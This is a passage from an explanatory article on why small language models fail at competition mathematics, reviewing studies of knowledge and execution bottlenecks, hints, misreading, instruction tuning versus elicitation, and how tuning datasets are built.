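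They give an example of each from a 4-billion-parameter model. In a physics question about the drag on an antenna, the model used the area of the rod's circular end, πr², where the formula uses diameter times length. Two of eight continuations from that point were right. In a medical question, the model did not connect a patient's loss of red blood cells with a leak around an artificial heart valve, and all eight continuations failed. When the missing fact was supplied, all eight continuations succeeded in physics and seven of eight in medicine. The model needed a fact in both cases, but the rule sorts states by their results rather than directly by cause, so it counts the physics state as an execution bottleneck because two continuations got past the error without help.

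The split can be uneven. On the 2024 AIME, 208 of Gemma-3-4B's 212 failures were on problems with a value of zero under the eight-sample rule.

Zero successes in eight tries is only a proxy for "unreachable", because eight tries from a state with a true success rate of 10% will all fail 43% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that with n samples per problem, any pass rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. Its experiments used at least 16,384 samples per problem for each model.

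Even very weak models can produce correct answers if they are sampled enough times. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% in at least one of 10,000 attempts. This is weak evidence that the model knows how to solve most of MATH, because many of the answers are small whole numbers and some of the successes are probably lucky guesses. A program that answered AIME questions with random numbers from 0 to 999 would have a pass@8 of 0.8% and a pass@10,000 of almost 100%.

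Lee and colleagues checked how much their rule depends on the number of samples. They took 160 states from failed attempts by Qwen3-4B and sampled 64 new continuations from each. In 76 of the states, the first eight continuations all failed, which the rule counts as "unreachable". By the 64th, 28 of the 76 had produced at least one success, so the rule had mislabelled more than a third of them if "unreachable" is taken literally. The other 48 probably had very low success rates, since a state with a true rate of 5% would fail 64 times in a row only about 4% of the time. The 28 reclassified states still responded to help as knowledge bottlenecks do, with a relevant hint raising their value substantially and a prompt to reconsider raising it only a little. The rule is therefore useful for predicting what kind of help will work, but it doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge altogether.

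A state can also have a value of zero because the model has already made a mistake. Suppose a model working on the divisibility problem above writes that 30 must divide n or n + 1. All eight continuations may build on that line and answer 66. The model then appears to lack the knowledge it needs, although it might solve the problem from a fresh start.

### Second thoughts and hints

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait" and "hmm". One theory is that small models fail because they do this too rarely, and so continue with a wrong approach that a larger model would abandon.

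Lee and colleagues tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Gemma 4 models with up to 12 billion. They used 93 competition problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT, plus the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond without their multiple-choice options. Each model attempted each problem 16 times. For the first experiment, they kept only the problems that a model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts.

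They then searched the models' solutions for nine hedging or checking words. At each of about 13,400 occurrences, they sampled eight continuations that kept the word and eight from the same point with all nine words banned. The difference in value between the two sets estimates the word's effect. Including another 57,000 in which they inserted their own text, they sampled 272,000 continuations.

The smaller models also wrote these words often, but the effect of a hedging word on the chance of success rose substantially with model size. Reflection helped mostly where the continuations gave a variety of answers and at least one was right, and it tended to make the model settle on a right answer that it was already reaching some of the time. The nine banned words include everyday ones such as "might" and "check", so a model that cannot write them may reason worse for reasons other than the loss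 of reflection. The researchers kept only problems that a model solved at least a quarter of the time, which left out those it never solves. For an ordinary instruction-tuned model, those are most of the AIME.

The second experiment started from wrong solutions. Lee and colleagues cut each one off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and inserted one of three things:

- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check.";
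- a relevant hint, written by the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro after it had solved the problem, and without the answer;
- a hint that belonged to a different problem.

At knowledge bottlenecks, unrelated hints did little, prompts to reconsider gave a modest gain, and relevant hints gave a much larger one. The unrelated hints are an important control because a state with no successes in eight tries cannot score lower when measured again, so some apparent gain would occur whatever the researchers inserted.

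Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics, as expected, since science questions depend more on particular facts. The term is slightly misleading for mathematics. The hints for most science questions supplied a missing fact, but those for mathematical problems described the key strategy or the direction of the derivation. A model that does better with a strategy hint may have learned every theorem involved and only failed to use the right one.

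Lee and colleagues found that relevant hints generally helped larger models more, even though small models get stuck more often. The gain appeared to drop for the largest Qwen and Gemma models, but the problems those models still failed were harder. When the researchers compared neighbouring sizes on the same problems, the gain kept rising with size.

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to send short questions to stronger models when it was stuck. This raised its pass@8 from 21.2% to 46.0% on 1,158 hard problems, mostly in science and medicine. On the 207 research-level mathematics problems among them, pass@8 rose from 8.3% to 21.8%.

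### Trying cases and using constraints

A hint that names a strategy saves the model from searching for one, and larger models seem to search differently. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) compared Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-OSS-20B on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Each model answered every question ten times. They kept the questions on which the larger model's pass rate was at least 0.6 higher, for example nine right answers against three. This left 115 questions for the Qwen3 pair, 21 of them in mathematics, and 106 for the GPT-OSS pair, 53 of them in mathematics.

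These are small fractions of the original 748 mathematics questions. On average across the three mathematics tests, Qwen3-32B scored only about 4 points higher than Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-120B about 9 points higher than GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison therefore describes only the minority of questions where model size makes a large and stable difference.

For each question, Lin and Huang paired the larger model's correct solutions with the smaller model's wrong ones. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the solutions in each pair and wrote short descriptions of what the larger model had done better. After removing near duplicates, the researchers had 1,824 descriptions for the two Qwen3 models and 1,963 for the two GPT-OSS models. They then grouped the descriptions by meaning.

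They conclude from the groups that larger models turn a problem into constraints and use these to rule out possibilities and check intermediate steps, while smaller models more often try cases. The largest Qwen3 group, with 447 descriptions, is about rewriting a question as a set of simpler conditions. One GPT-OSS group is about rewriting a problem in terms of remainders and finding their repeating period.

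A solver can take either route on the divisibility problem. The solution above uses constraints, which explain why the pattern repeats, so the solver can rely on the pattern up to 1000.

A solver who tries cases finds that 5, 9, 14, 15, 20, 24, 29 and 30 work. The gaps between them repeat in the pattern 4, 5, 1, 5. A solver who notices this can still get 266, because the AIME doesn't ask for a proof. A solver who doesn't notice has to check a thousand products, and with 99.9% accuracy on each, the chance of getting them all right is 37%. Trying cases is a reasonable way to start, but it goes wrong if the solver never finds a rule.

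Lin and Huang also examined where the smaller models first went wrong, using five stages from mathematics teaching: reading, comprehension, transformation (turning the question into valid mathematics), process skills (carrying out the steps) and encoding (writing the answer in the required form). The first errors clustered at transformation and process skills. When a model failed the same question several times, it tended to fail at the same stage, which Lin and Huang take as evidence of consistent weaknesses rather than chance. But the stages are so broad that a model could make a different calculation error in every run and still count as perfectly consistent. Errors were less consistent in mathematics than in the other three subjects.

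There are two reasons to be careful about applying these findings to small models. First, the smaller model in each pair had 8 or 20 billion parameters, which is too many to count as small here, although GPT-OSS-20B uses only 3.6 billion for each token. Second, language models did most of the interpreting. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions knowing which solution was correct, and was told to explain why it succeeded. GPT-5.2 then named the groups and helped choose between groupings. Lin and Huang did not run the same procedure on questions where the smaller model did better, so similar praise might have turned up for any correct solution. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it agrees with the finding that hints about strategy help.

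### Misreading the question

Models with around a billion parameters sometimes fail because they misunderstand the problem. *Decoupling Understanding from Reasoning via Problem Space Mapping for Small-scale Model Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. In one, 12 people are on a bus that can hold at most 36, and 4 more get on. Asked how many people are on the bus now, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct correctly added 12 and 4 to get 16, but then subtracted 16 from the irrelevant capacity of 36 and answered 20.

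In another problem, a man buys 12 concert tickets at $40 each, with 5% off every ticket beyond the tenth. The correct answer is $476. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave the discount on the first ten tickets and answered $418. When the discount was reworded as "on each ticket beyond the 10th ticket", the same model answered correctly.

Wang and colleagues designed a training method, DURIT, to reduce this kind of error. They presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. It has three steps:

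1. A 3-billion-parameter model learns to rewrite questions in clearer, more uniform language. It earns a reward when the small model solves the rewritten question and a penalty if the new wording gives away part of the solution.
2. The small model answers the rewritten questions, and the researchers keep its correct solutions. They then train it to produce the same solutions from the original wording, so that it no longer needs the rewriter.
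3. The small model goes through reinforcement learning on the original questions, with a reward for correct answers.

All the training questions came from GSM8K. The table shows scores, in percent, on MATH-500 and on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K test with 1,209 problems. "Rewriting only" means another model rewrites each question and the small model answers it without further training. The DURIT scores are for one round of the three steps.

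| Model | Test | As released | Rewriting only | Reinforcement learning only | DURIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GSM8K-Platinum | 45.7 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 27.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GSM8K-Platinum | 30.5 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 22.6 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K-Platinum | 72.5 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
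| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 50.2 | 53.6 |

The "rewriting only" column is the closest measure of how much misreading lowers scores. On the grade-school problems, clearer wording raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 5.3 points and the 0.5-billion model's by 1.5 points, about one standard error. It lowered the 1.5-billion model's score by 1.9 points. Rewriting can also drop a detail or introduce a mistake, so the true effect of misreading may be somewhat larger. But these figures don't suggest that misreading is the main reason even very small models fail.

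DURIT ends with the same reinforcement learning as the column before it, so the difference between the last two columns shows what the work on wording adds. The difference ranges from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.6, and training takes roughly twice as long (11.9 hours against 6.2 for the smallest model). Wang and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of 2 or 3 points are not very reliable. Across six tests, including one of logical reasoning, DURIT averaged 1.0 to 4.0 points higher than reinforcement learning alone at all three sizes.

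Wang and colleagues also compared accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems with accuracy on variants that had different names and numbers. For the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the variants was 24% lower in relative terms before any further training, 19% lower after reinforcement learning and 7% lower after DURIT. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the drops were 10%, 14% and 11%, so DURIT made it no more robust than it was at the start. Wang and colleagues tested no model above 1.5 billion parameters. In the 8- and 20-billion-parameter models that Lin and Huang studied, the first errors were mostly in the mathematics rather than the reading, so misreading probably matters less as models grow.

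### Which cause dominates on which problems

On grade-school problems, most failures are errors of execution. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) reports results for LLaMA-2 7B, an older Meta model, after tuning on about 7,500 solutions. Of the model's solutions to GSM8K problems, 48.2% were correct. But for 97.7% of the problems, at least one of 256 attempts was correct, so the model could reach nearly every answer but did so unreliably.

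The unreliability comes from the arithmetic slips and set-up errors described earlier, along with some misreading by models with around a billion parameters. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Rong and colleagues that smaller models are more prone to calculation errors.

With 256 attempts per problem, the same LLaMA-2 model reached a correct answer at least once on 72.0% of MATH problems, but only 7.9% of its individual solutions were correct. Some of the gap must again be luck, but the rest shows that execution also limits the model on harder problems, where its success rate is much lower.

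Hints give the best evidence of what small models lack on competition problems. In *HintMR* (2026), hints from a larger model raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's score from 75.7% to 85.1% on a sample of 74 MATH-500 problems. On 75 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition and exam problems, they raised it from 46.7% to 78.7%. The samples are small, but a 32-point gain is much larger than sampling noise. Hints from a small model that had not learned to write them lowered the score to 36.0%, so bad hints can be worse than none.

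In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models can find the key idea in a solution and whether they can use it. They took 182 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, and wrote down the central observation behind each solution, which human experts checked. They tested 12 models. Qwen3.5-4B solved 26.4% of the problems alone and 56.0% when given the key idea. It could state the key idea for only 6.6% of the problems without help, but for 70.9% after reading a full solution.

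Xing and colleagues conclude that finding the idea is the dominant bottleneck, partly because the models had failed to state it in 83.6% of the cases they failed to solve. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models failed to state the idea in about 74% of all cases, including the ones they solved, when the results are averaged over the 12 models. Qwen3.5-4B solved four times as many problems as it could state the idea for, presumably because it found the idea while working on the problem.

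The gain from receiving the idea is better evidence. The idea removed about 40% of Qwen3.5-4B's failures, though 44% of the problems stayed unsolved even with it. It removed 60% of failures for GPT-5.4, a far larger model from OpenAI, which fits the finding that larger models use hints better. Three larger models that had to state an idea themselves before using it gained almost nothing or did worse, so the benefit comes from the content of the idea rather than from splitting the task in two.

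*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on GSM8K, the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam after giving them part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly as the models were given more of the solution, even for models that scored near zero without help, and there was no sharp point at which a model went from lacking the knowledge to having it. Larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at every level of help. When the hint was the beginning of the solution, accuracy barely rose until the hint included most of the solution, which suggests that finding a way to start is not the whole difficulty.

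An ordinary instruction-tuned small model fails on competition problems mainly because it does not find a workable approach, and it would often fail to carry one out if it did. The hint experiments don't show how much of this is due to missing knowledge and how much to unguided search, because a hint that names the strategy makes up for both. They also somewhat overstate the importance of ideas, since a good hint shortens the solution and leaves fewer steps to get wrong. In small reasoning models, by contrast, execution and knowledge both account for a large share of the failures. Qwen3-4B solved 60% of the 2025 AIME in a single attempt, and about half of the states that Lee and colleagues sampled from its failed attempts at mathematics and science problems still led to a right answer within eight tries.

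## Whether instruction tuning teaches mathematics or draws it out

Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning gives a small model methods it lacked or only makes it more reliable at what it picked up in pretraining. If tuning can add methods, more of it might help the model find a workable approach to competition problems. Otherwise, the base model limits what tuning can achieve. The answer seems to depend on the base model and on where the training solutions come from.

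### What happens during instruction tuning

Each training example pairs a request with a good answer. For the greengrocer's problem, the request is the problem itself, and the answer might read, "The crates hold 6 × 20 = 120 apples, and 120 − 15 = 105 are left. These fill 105 ÷ 5 = 21 bags, so she takes 21 × $2 = $42." Developers usually put the final answer in a fixed form, such as a box, and add a marker that ends the text.

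Tuning works token by token, as pretraining does. At each position, the model receives the problem and the correct answer up to that point and predicts the next token. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the problem and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for the mathematics part of an Indian engineering entrance exam, uses the same expression but adds up the tokens instead of averaging them, which gives long solutions more weight.

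Suppose the answer contains the five tokens "105 ÷ 5 = 21" and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.92, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.22, and the loss is the average, 0.39. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.68 would have the same loss. Training lowers the loss over all the examples, usually in a few passes through them.

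The formula gives every token the same weight, so the model can lower its loss by learning the style of the solutions as well as by learning mathematics. Unless the training solutions contain mistakes and corrections, the model is also trained only to continue from correct partial solutions. In a test it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

After tuning, the model writes steps without being asked, puts its final answer where a grader can find it, and stops when it has finished. A base model may do none of this, even if its mathematics is right, so evaluators of base models often use pass@k with many samples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large base model, cites frequent formatting errors and large differences between samples as reasons. It also found that scores on MATH-500 depend heavily on the worked examples in the prompt, and that longer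 examples generally help. So some of the gap between a base model and its tuned version comes from format and prompting.

### The two positions

On the first position, tuning draws out an ability that the base model already has:

1. A base model can write many different solutions to a problem, and some of them are correct.
2. The correct ones are often too rare for the model to score well with a single attempt.
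3. Tuning makes the correct solutions more common, but adds few that the base model could not have written.

If instruction tuning only draws out mathematics the base model already knows, a higher score after tuning would show that the model is more reliable, not that it can do more mathematics. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) puts this view strongly, saying that post-training "in fact does not add much", because base models can match or beat their tuned versions on pass@k when k is large enough.

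On the second position, tuning adds skill:

1. Tuned models solve some problems that their base models practically never solve, even with many attempts.
2. Better formatting and lucky guesses do not explain these successes.
3. The training solutions contain methods or facts that the base model lacked or could not use.

The claim that instruction tuning draws out existing ability is trivially true if it only means that the base model could write the solution. A language model gives some probability to almost every sequence of tokens, so it could in principle write any proof by accident. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) avoid this problem by considering only the outputs a model can produce within a practical budget of samples and search, which they call its accessible support. They call training elicitation if it makes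 outputs in this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set.

Li and Liu compare p₀, the probability that the base model gives to an answer, with p_demo, the answer's probability in the training data. The logarithm of the ratio p_demo/p₀ measures how far tuning has to move the model. If the base model writes an answer one time in twenty and the answer should appear 60% of the time, the ratio is 12. If the base model writes it once in a billion attempts, the ratio is 600 million. They argue that when p₀ approaches zero, tuning no longer adjusts existing behaviour.

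They also argue that the same loss can either teach mathematics or draw it out, depending on the source of the solutions. A model trained on its own best answers mostly learns to be consistent, while solutions from a stronger source may contain something new. The boundary between the two depends on the budget, though, as it did for the eight-sample rule of Lee and colleagues.

### Evidence that the base model already has the ability

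The best-known early evidence is the large gap, described above, between LLaMA-2 7B's MATH scores with one attempt and with 256. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* attributes the higher score to the base model's ability, although the model tested had already been instruction-tuned. The paper's reason is that such tuning does not add ability, which is the point in dispute.

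The effect of more tuning data is more informative. Increasing the number of examples from 7,500 to 960,000 for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 49.5% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 7.9% to 40.6% on MATH. In a 70-billion-parameter version, pass@256 hardly changed as the data grew, while the share of correct solutions rose a great deal. This is what the first position predicts, although pass@256 on GSM8K already had little room to rise.

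The paper also estimated the accuracy of each reasoning step on GSM8K, assuming that a model with per-step accuracy p solves an n-step problem with probability pⁿ. For the 7-billion-parameter model, per-step accuracy rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000, which raises the chance of solving a five-step problem from 31% to 74%. Calculation errors fell faster than reasoning errors. A model that calculates more accurately has arguably learned something, so better reliability and new skill are hard to separate even here.

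Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, so better evidence would come from a method that makes the base model solve more problems on a single attempt without further training.

Karan and Du (2025) found such a method in *Reasoning with Sampling*. The usual way to make a model more consistent is to lower its temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier at each position. Karan and Du apply the same idea to whole solutions by raising the probability of each one to a power, here 4, so that solutions with high overall probability become much more common.

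The two methods can favour different solutions. Suppose a model writes solution A 40% of the time and each of three others 20% of the time, and the three others share a first word that differs from A's. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives A a weight of 0.16 against 0.04 for each of the others, so A comes up 57% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the first word gives A's first word a weight of 0.16 against 0.36 for the shared one, so A comes up only 31% of the time.

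Computing the new probability of every possible solution is not feasible, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting. The model writes a draft, picks a random point in it and writes a new continuation from there. It keeps the new version if that version is likely enough compared with the old one, and sometimes keeps a less likely one. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and uses no information about the right answer. The table shows percentage scores on MATH-500, with a single final answer per problem.

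| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

There is a similar dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches mathematics or draws it out. For the two base models, better sampling closes most of the gap with reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19 points, so a comparison that samples a base model at the normal temperature can make tuning look much better than it is. The only small model in the table, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was already instruction-tuned and still gained 11 points from better sampling.

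Power sampling can only favour solutions that are already fairly likely under the model. If the right approach is very unlikely, power sampling makes it even rarer. The results on MATH-500 therefore support the first position for problems that the base model can often solve, but they provide little evidence about the AIME.

### Steering a base model to reason like a tuned one

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn base models into reasoning models without changing their parameters. They used a small network to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier point. For each kind, they found a vector that makes the base model write that kind of step when it is added to the model's internal values.

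In the test, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Whenever the two predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determines which vector to add. The test measures how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models this combination closes. The results on MATH-500 for pairs with up to 1.5 billion parameters are below, in percent.

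| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 |

Across three tests and four model sizes, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, which are tuned on a stronger model's solutions. That figure seems to include a 32-billion-parameter model that had both kinds of training. Without it, the four distilled models average about 8%. The two smallest distilled pairs gained essentially nothing, and the larger ones gained more.

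Steering with random vectors made the base models worse, so the paper's own vectors do carry useful information. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly draws out steps a model already knows by teaching it when to use them, while distillation teaches it new ones.

I would not read the distillation result as proof of teaching.

It may only mean that the researchers did not find good enough vectors, as they acknowledge. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored much higher than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so there was a larger improvement to reproduce. And the steered base model does not work alone, because the reasoning model determines where it changes course.

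### Evidence that tuning adds skill

Enough tuning can teach mathematics. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical solutions without any pretraining, and so with no earlier ability to draw out, wrote a coherent solution to a problem from the 2025 AIME. Skill learned from tuning on mathematics did not carry over to programming, or the reverse, which suggests that the models learned something specific to their training data. Ordinary instruction tuning is very different because it starts from a capable base model and uses much less data.

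The harder test is to tune a model on problems it almost never solves, and there the results are less encouraging. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tuned a model on worked solutions to s1K, a small set of very hard problems, and the model scored lower on mathematics tests than it had before. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the model learns to imitate long solutions token by token. A different method, which split each solution into steps and rewarded the model for steps similar to an expert's, did better. So the model could learn something from the solutions, but the usual loss was a poor way to teach it.

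*QED-Nano* (2026) describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter model. The developers tuned it on 7,500 proofs that DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters, had written for olympiad problems. The tuned model learned what long proofs look like but not how to organise one. Although no training example was longer than 45,000 tokens, it often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was wrong, and repeated itself or wandered until it reached its length limit.

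### Base models against their tuned versions

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, used pass@20 to compare eight base models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the scores, in percent, for the three small models and one larger one. On GSM8K, they tested each model with no worked examples in the prompt and with eight.

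| Model | Version | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | base | 86.5 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | tuned | 84.8 | 85.8 | 78.0 |
| SmolLM3 | base | 86.5 | 93.3 | 72.0 |
| SmolLM3 | tuned | 72.0 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3B | base | 56.7 | 73.9 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3B | tuned | 61.9 | 81.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | base | 97.7 | 93.0 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | tuned | 67.9 | 96.1 | 73.4 |

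Without examples in the prompt, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM3 outscore the instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, by 1.7 and 14.5 points respectively. SmolLM3's base version also scores higher with eight examples. On MATH-500, all three small models score higher after tuning, and Llama-3B's score more than doubles. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuning helps small models substantially on harder problems, while its benefit for very large models is mixed and often marginal.

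The base and tuned models were tested under different conditions. Each base model started its 20 attempts with 20 different first tokens and then always chose the most likely next token. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the attempts nearly identical, so in effect they had little more than one try. The tuned models also had to answer in a structured data format, while a second language model extracted the base models' answers from free text.

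The format probably explains most of the cases where the base model wins without examples. Sassella and colleagues measured 94.3% on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B with a single attempt, far above the 67.9% it scored here with 20. The grader also affects the results. When a different program checks the answers to MATH-500, the base version's 12.4-point lead for Qwen3-8B disappears, and the tuned version's lead for Llama-3B shrinks from 38 points to 31.

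When given no examples, the base versions of the three small models also outscored the tuned versions by 12 to 33 points on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. But the figures for the base versions of SmolLM3 and Llama-3B are identical to two decimal places in six of the seven categories. That is very unlikely for two different models, so at least one of the rows is probably a mistake. Munjal and colleagues also tried altered versions of MATH-500 problems, on which the tuned models scored much lower.

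The result for Llama-3B on MATH-500 matters most to the dispute, because the flaws in sampling favour the base model and it still does much worse. The tuned version solved at least 191 problems that the base version missed in all 20 attempts. This seems to support the second position, but the base model may have been able to solve many of those problems, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 36% chance of missing it 20 times in a row. The separate model that extracted the answers had only 0.6 billion parameters and may also have missed some correct ones.

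### Instruction-tuned models against reasoning models

If short solutions mostly teach reliability, training on long chains may add something else, such as the ability to recover from mistakes. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones of 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours and errors in each solution. On MATH-500, the reasoning models scored 81.4% and the instruction-tuned models 74.3%.

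Solutions without a detected error were almost always right in both groups. Judging by the scores, both groups made at least one error in about 30% of their solutions, and nearly all of the difference in their scores came from how often they recovered from errors. The reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of the solutions with errors, compared with 17.8% for the other models. They corrected themselves in 54.6% of all solutions, compared with 12.5% for the other models.

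The measure of recovery overstates how often models correct themselves, because it also counts lucky guesses, where wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. The judge found lucky guesses in 7.9% of the reasoning models' solutions and 3.6% of the others', about two thirds of the recoveries in each group. The instruction-tuned models also corrected themselves some of the time, so at least part of what looks like a new skill is an existing behaviour becoming more common.

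Only two of the text-only comparisons, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, match a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. One of the other comparison models is a base model. Nyandwi and colleagues also examined versions of OLMo-3-7B that had been through supervised tuning but not the later stages. Both versions came from the same base model, but the one tuned for reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of its solutions and the ordinary instruction-tuned one in 1.0%. Supervised tuning alone can therefore produce the shift towards words such as "wait", whether or not the corrections are any good.

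Prompts can also change these behaviours. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 84.8% on MATH-500. Its score rose to 90.6% when the prompt told it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant area of knowledge and notice missing information, but fell to 80.2% when the prompt told it to express doubt at every step. The instructions contained no mathematics, so the gain must come from an ability that the model already had but did not use consistently.

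### An observation that would separate the positions

The most direct test is to find problems that the base model never solves and see whether tuning makes it solve them. Researchers would sample perhaps 1,000 solutions to each problem from the base model, using a good prompt, a suitable temperature and a lenient way of finding the final answer. The problems should have answers that are hard to guess, as on the AIME. If the model fails all 1,000 times, its true success rate on that problem is probably below 0.3%.

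They would then tune the model on other problems, making sure the training data contains no copies of the ones they set aside, and test it on the set-aside problems. If the first position is right, the tuned model will still almost never solve them, and it will improve only on problems the base model solved occasionally. If the tuned model instead solves many of them, say 30% of the time on a single attempt, its success rate has risen at least a hundredfold, and the second position is the better description.

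Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first gives the untuned model a prompt or steering vector that contains no mathematics. If the model then solves the problems, it already had the ability, but ordinary sampling did not bring it out. The second tunes another copy of the model on solutions from a different area, such as algebra for a number theory test. Similar gains in both copies would suggest that tuning changed general habits such as writing out steps. A gain only in the copy tuned on the matching area would suggest that the model learned methods from the solutions.

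None of the comparisons above does all of this. There is good evidence that instruction tuning draws out existing ability on GSM8K and the easier part of MATH, where base models often find the answer and tuning makes them find it more consistently. Distillation in very small models is the best candidate for teaching new mathematics. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to do neither on the AIME, judging by the six instruction-tuned models that scored zero in both years.

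## Choosing and checking the training problems

Ordinary instruction tuning does little to raise AIME scores, perhaps because developers train on the wrong problems. Good problems are scarce. GSM8K and MATH have about 7,500 training problems each, so developers use other language models to write most of the examples. They then have to decide how many to generate, how varied and hard to make them, and how carefully to check them.

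### How developers build a tuning set

Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, built one of the largest open sets for mathematics. Their seed problems were the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, and a model with 405 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, did the writing. They worked in four steps:

1. The large model solves each seed problem many times, and the researchers keep the solutions whose final answer matches the key.
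2. The model writes new problems. Its prompt shows five pairs of an original problem and a similar new one.
3. The researchers remove near copies of test problems, which would inflate later scores. A search finds the five test problems closest in meaning to each new one, and the large model judges twice, with the order swapped, whether the two are paraphrases. A single yes in the ten judgements is enough to discard the new problem.
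4. The model solves each remaining new problem 32 times. These problems have no answer key, so the researchers treat the most common answer as correct and keep the solutions that reach it.

For example, the model might turn the greengrocer's problem into one about a florist who buys 8 boxes of 12 roses, throws away 6 roses and sells the rest in bunches of 10 at $7 a bunch. If 25 of the 32 solutions get $63, four don't subtract the discarded roses and get $67.20, and three get other answers, the 25 that got $63 go into the set.

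The third step removed about 50,000 of 569,000 new problems. The researchers also deleted solutions with arithmetic mistakes and split long calculations into shorter ones. The finished set has 14 million examples but only about 607,000 different problems.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model tuned on this set scored 67.8% on MATH, 16 points more than Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The gain was 6 points at the easiest level and 16 to 19 points at the other four. On the 2024 AIME, however, the model solved 3 of 30 problems and Meta's version solved 2, which is no real difference. Taking the most common of 256 answers to each problem raised the MATH score to 76.1% and left the AIME score at 3.

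### More problems or more solutions

A training set can grow by adding problems or by adding solutions to the same problems. Toshniwal and colleagues compared the two on the 8-billion-parameter model by fixing the size at 256,000 examples. One set had 1,000 different problems with about 256 solutions each, and another had 6,500 with about 39 each. The model scored 10.5 points higher on held-out MATH problems when trained on the set with 6,500 problems.

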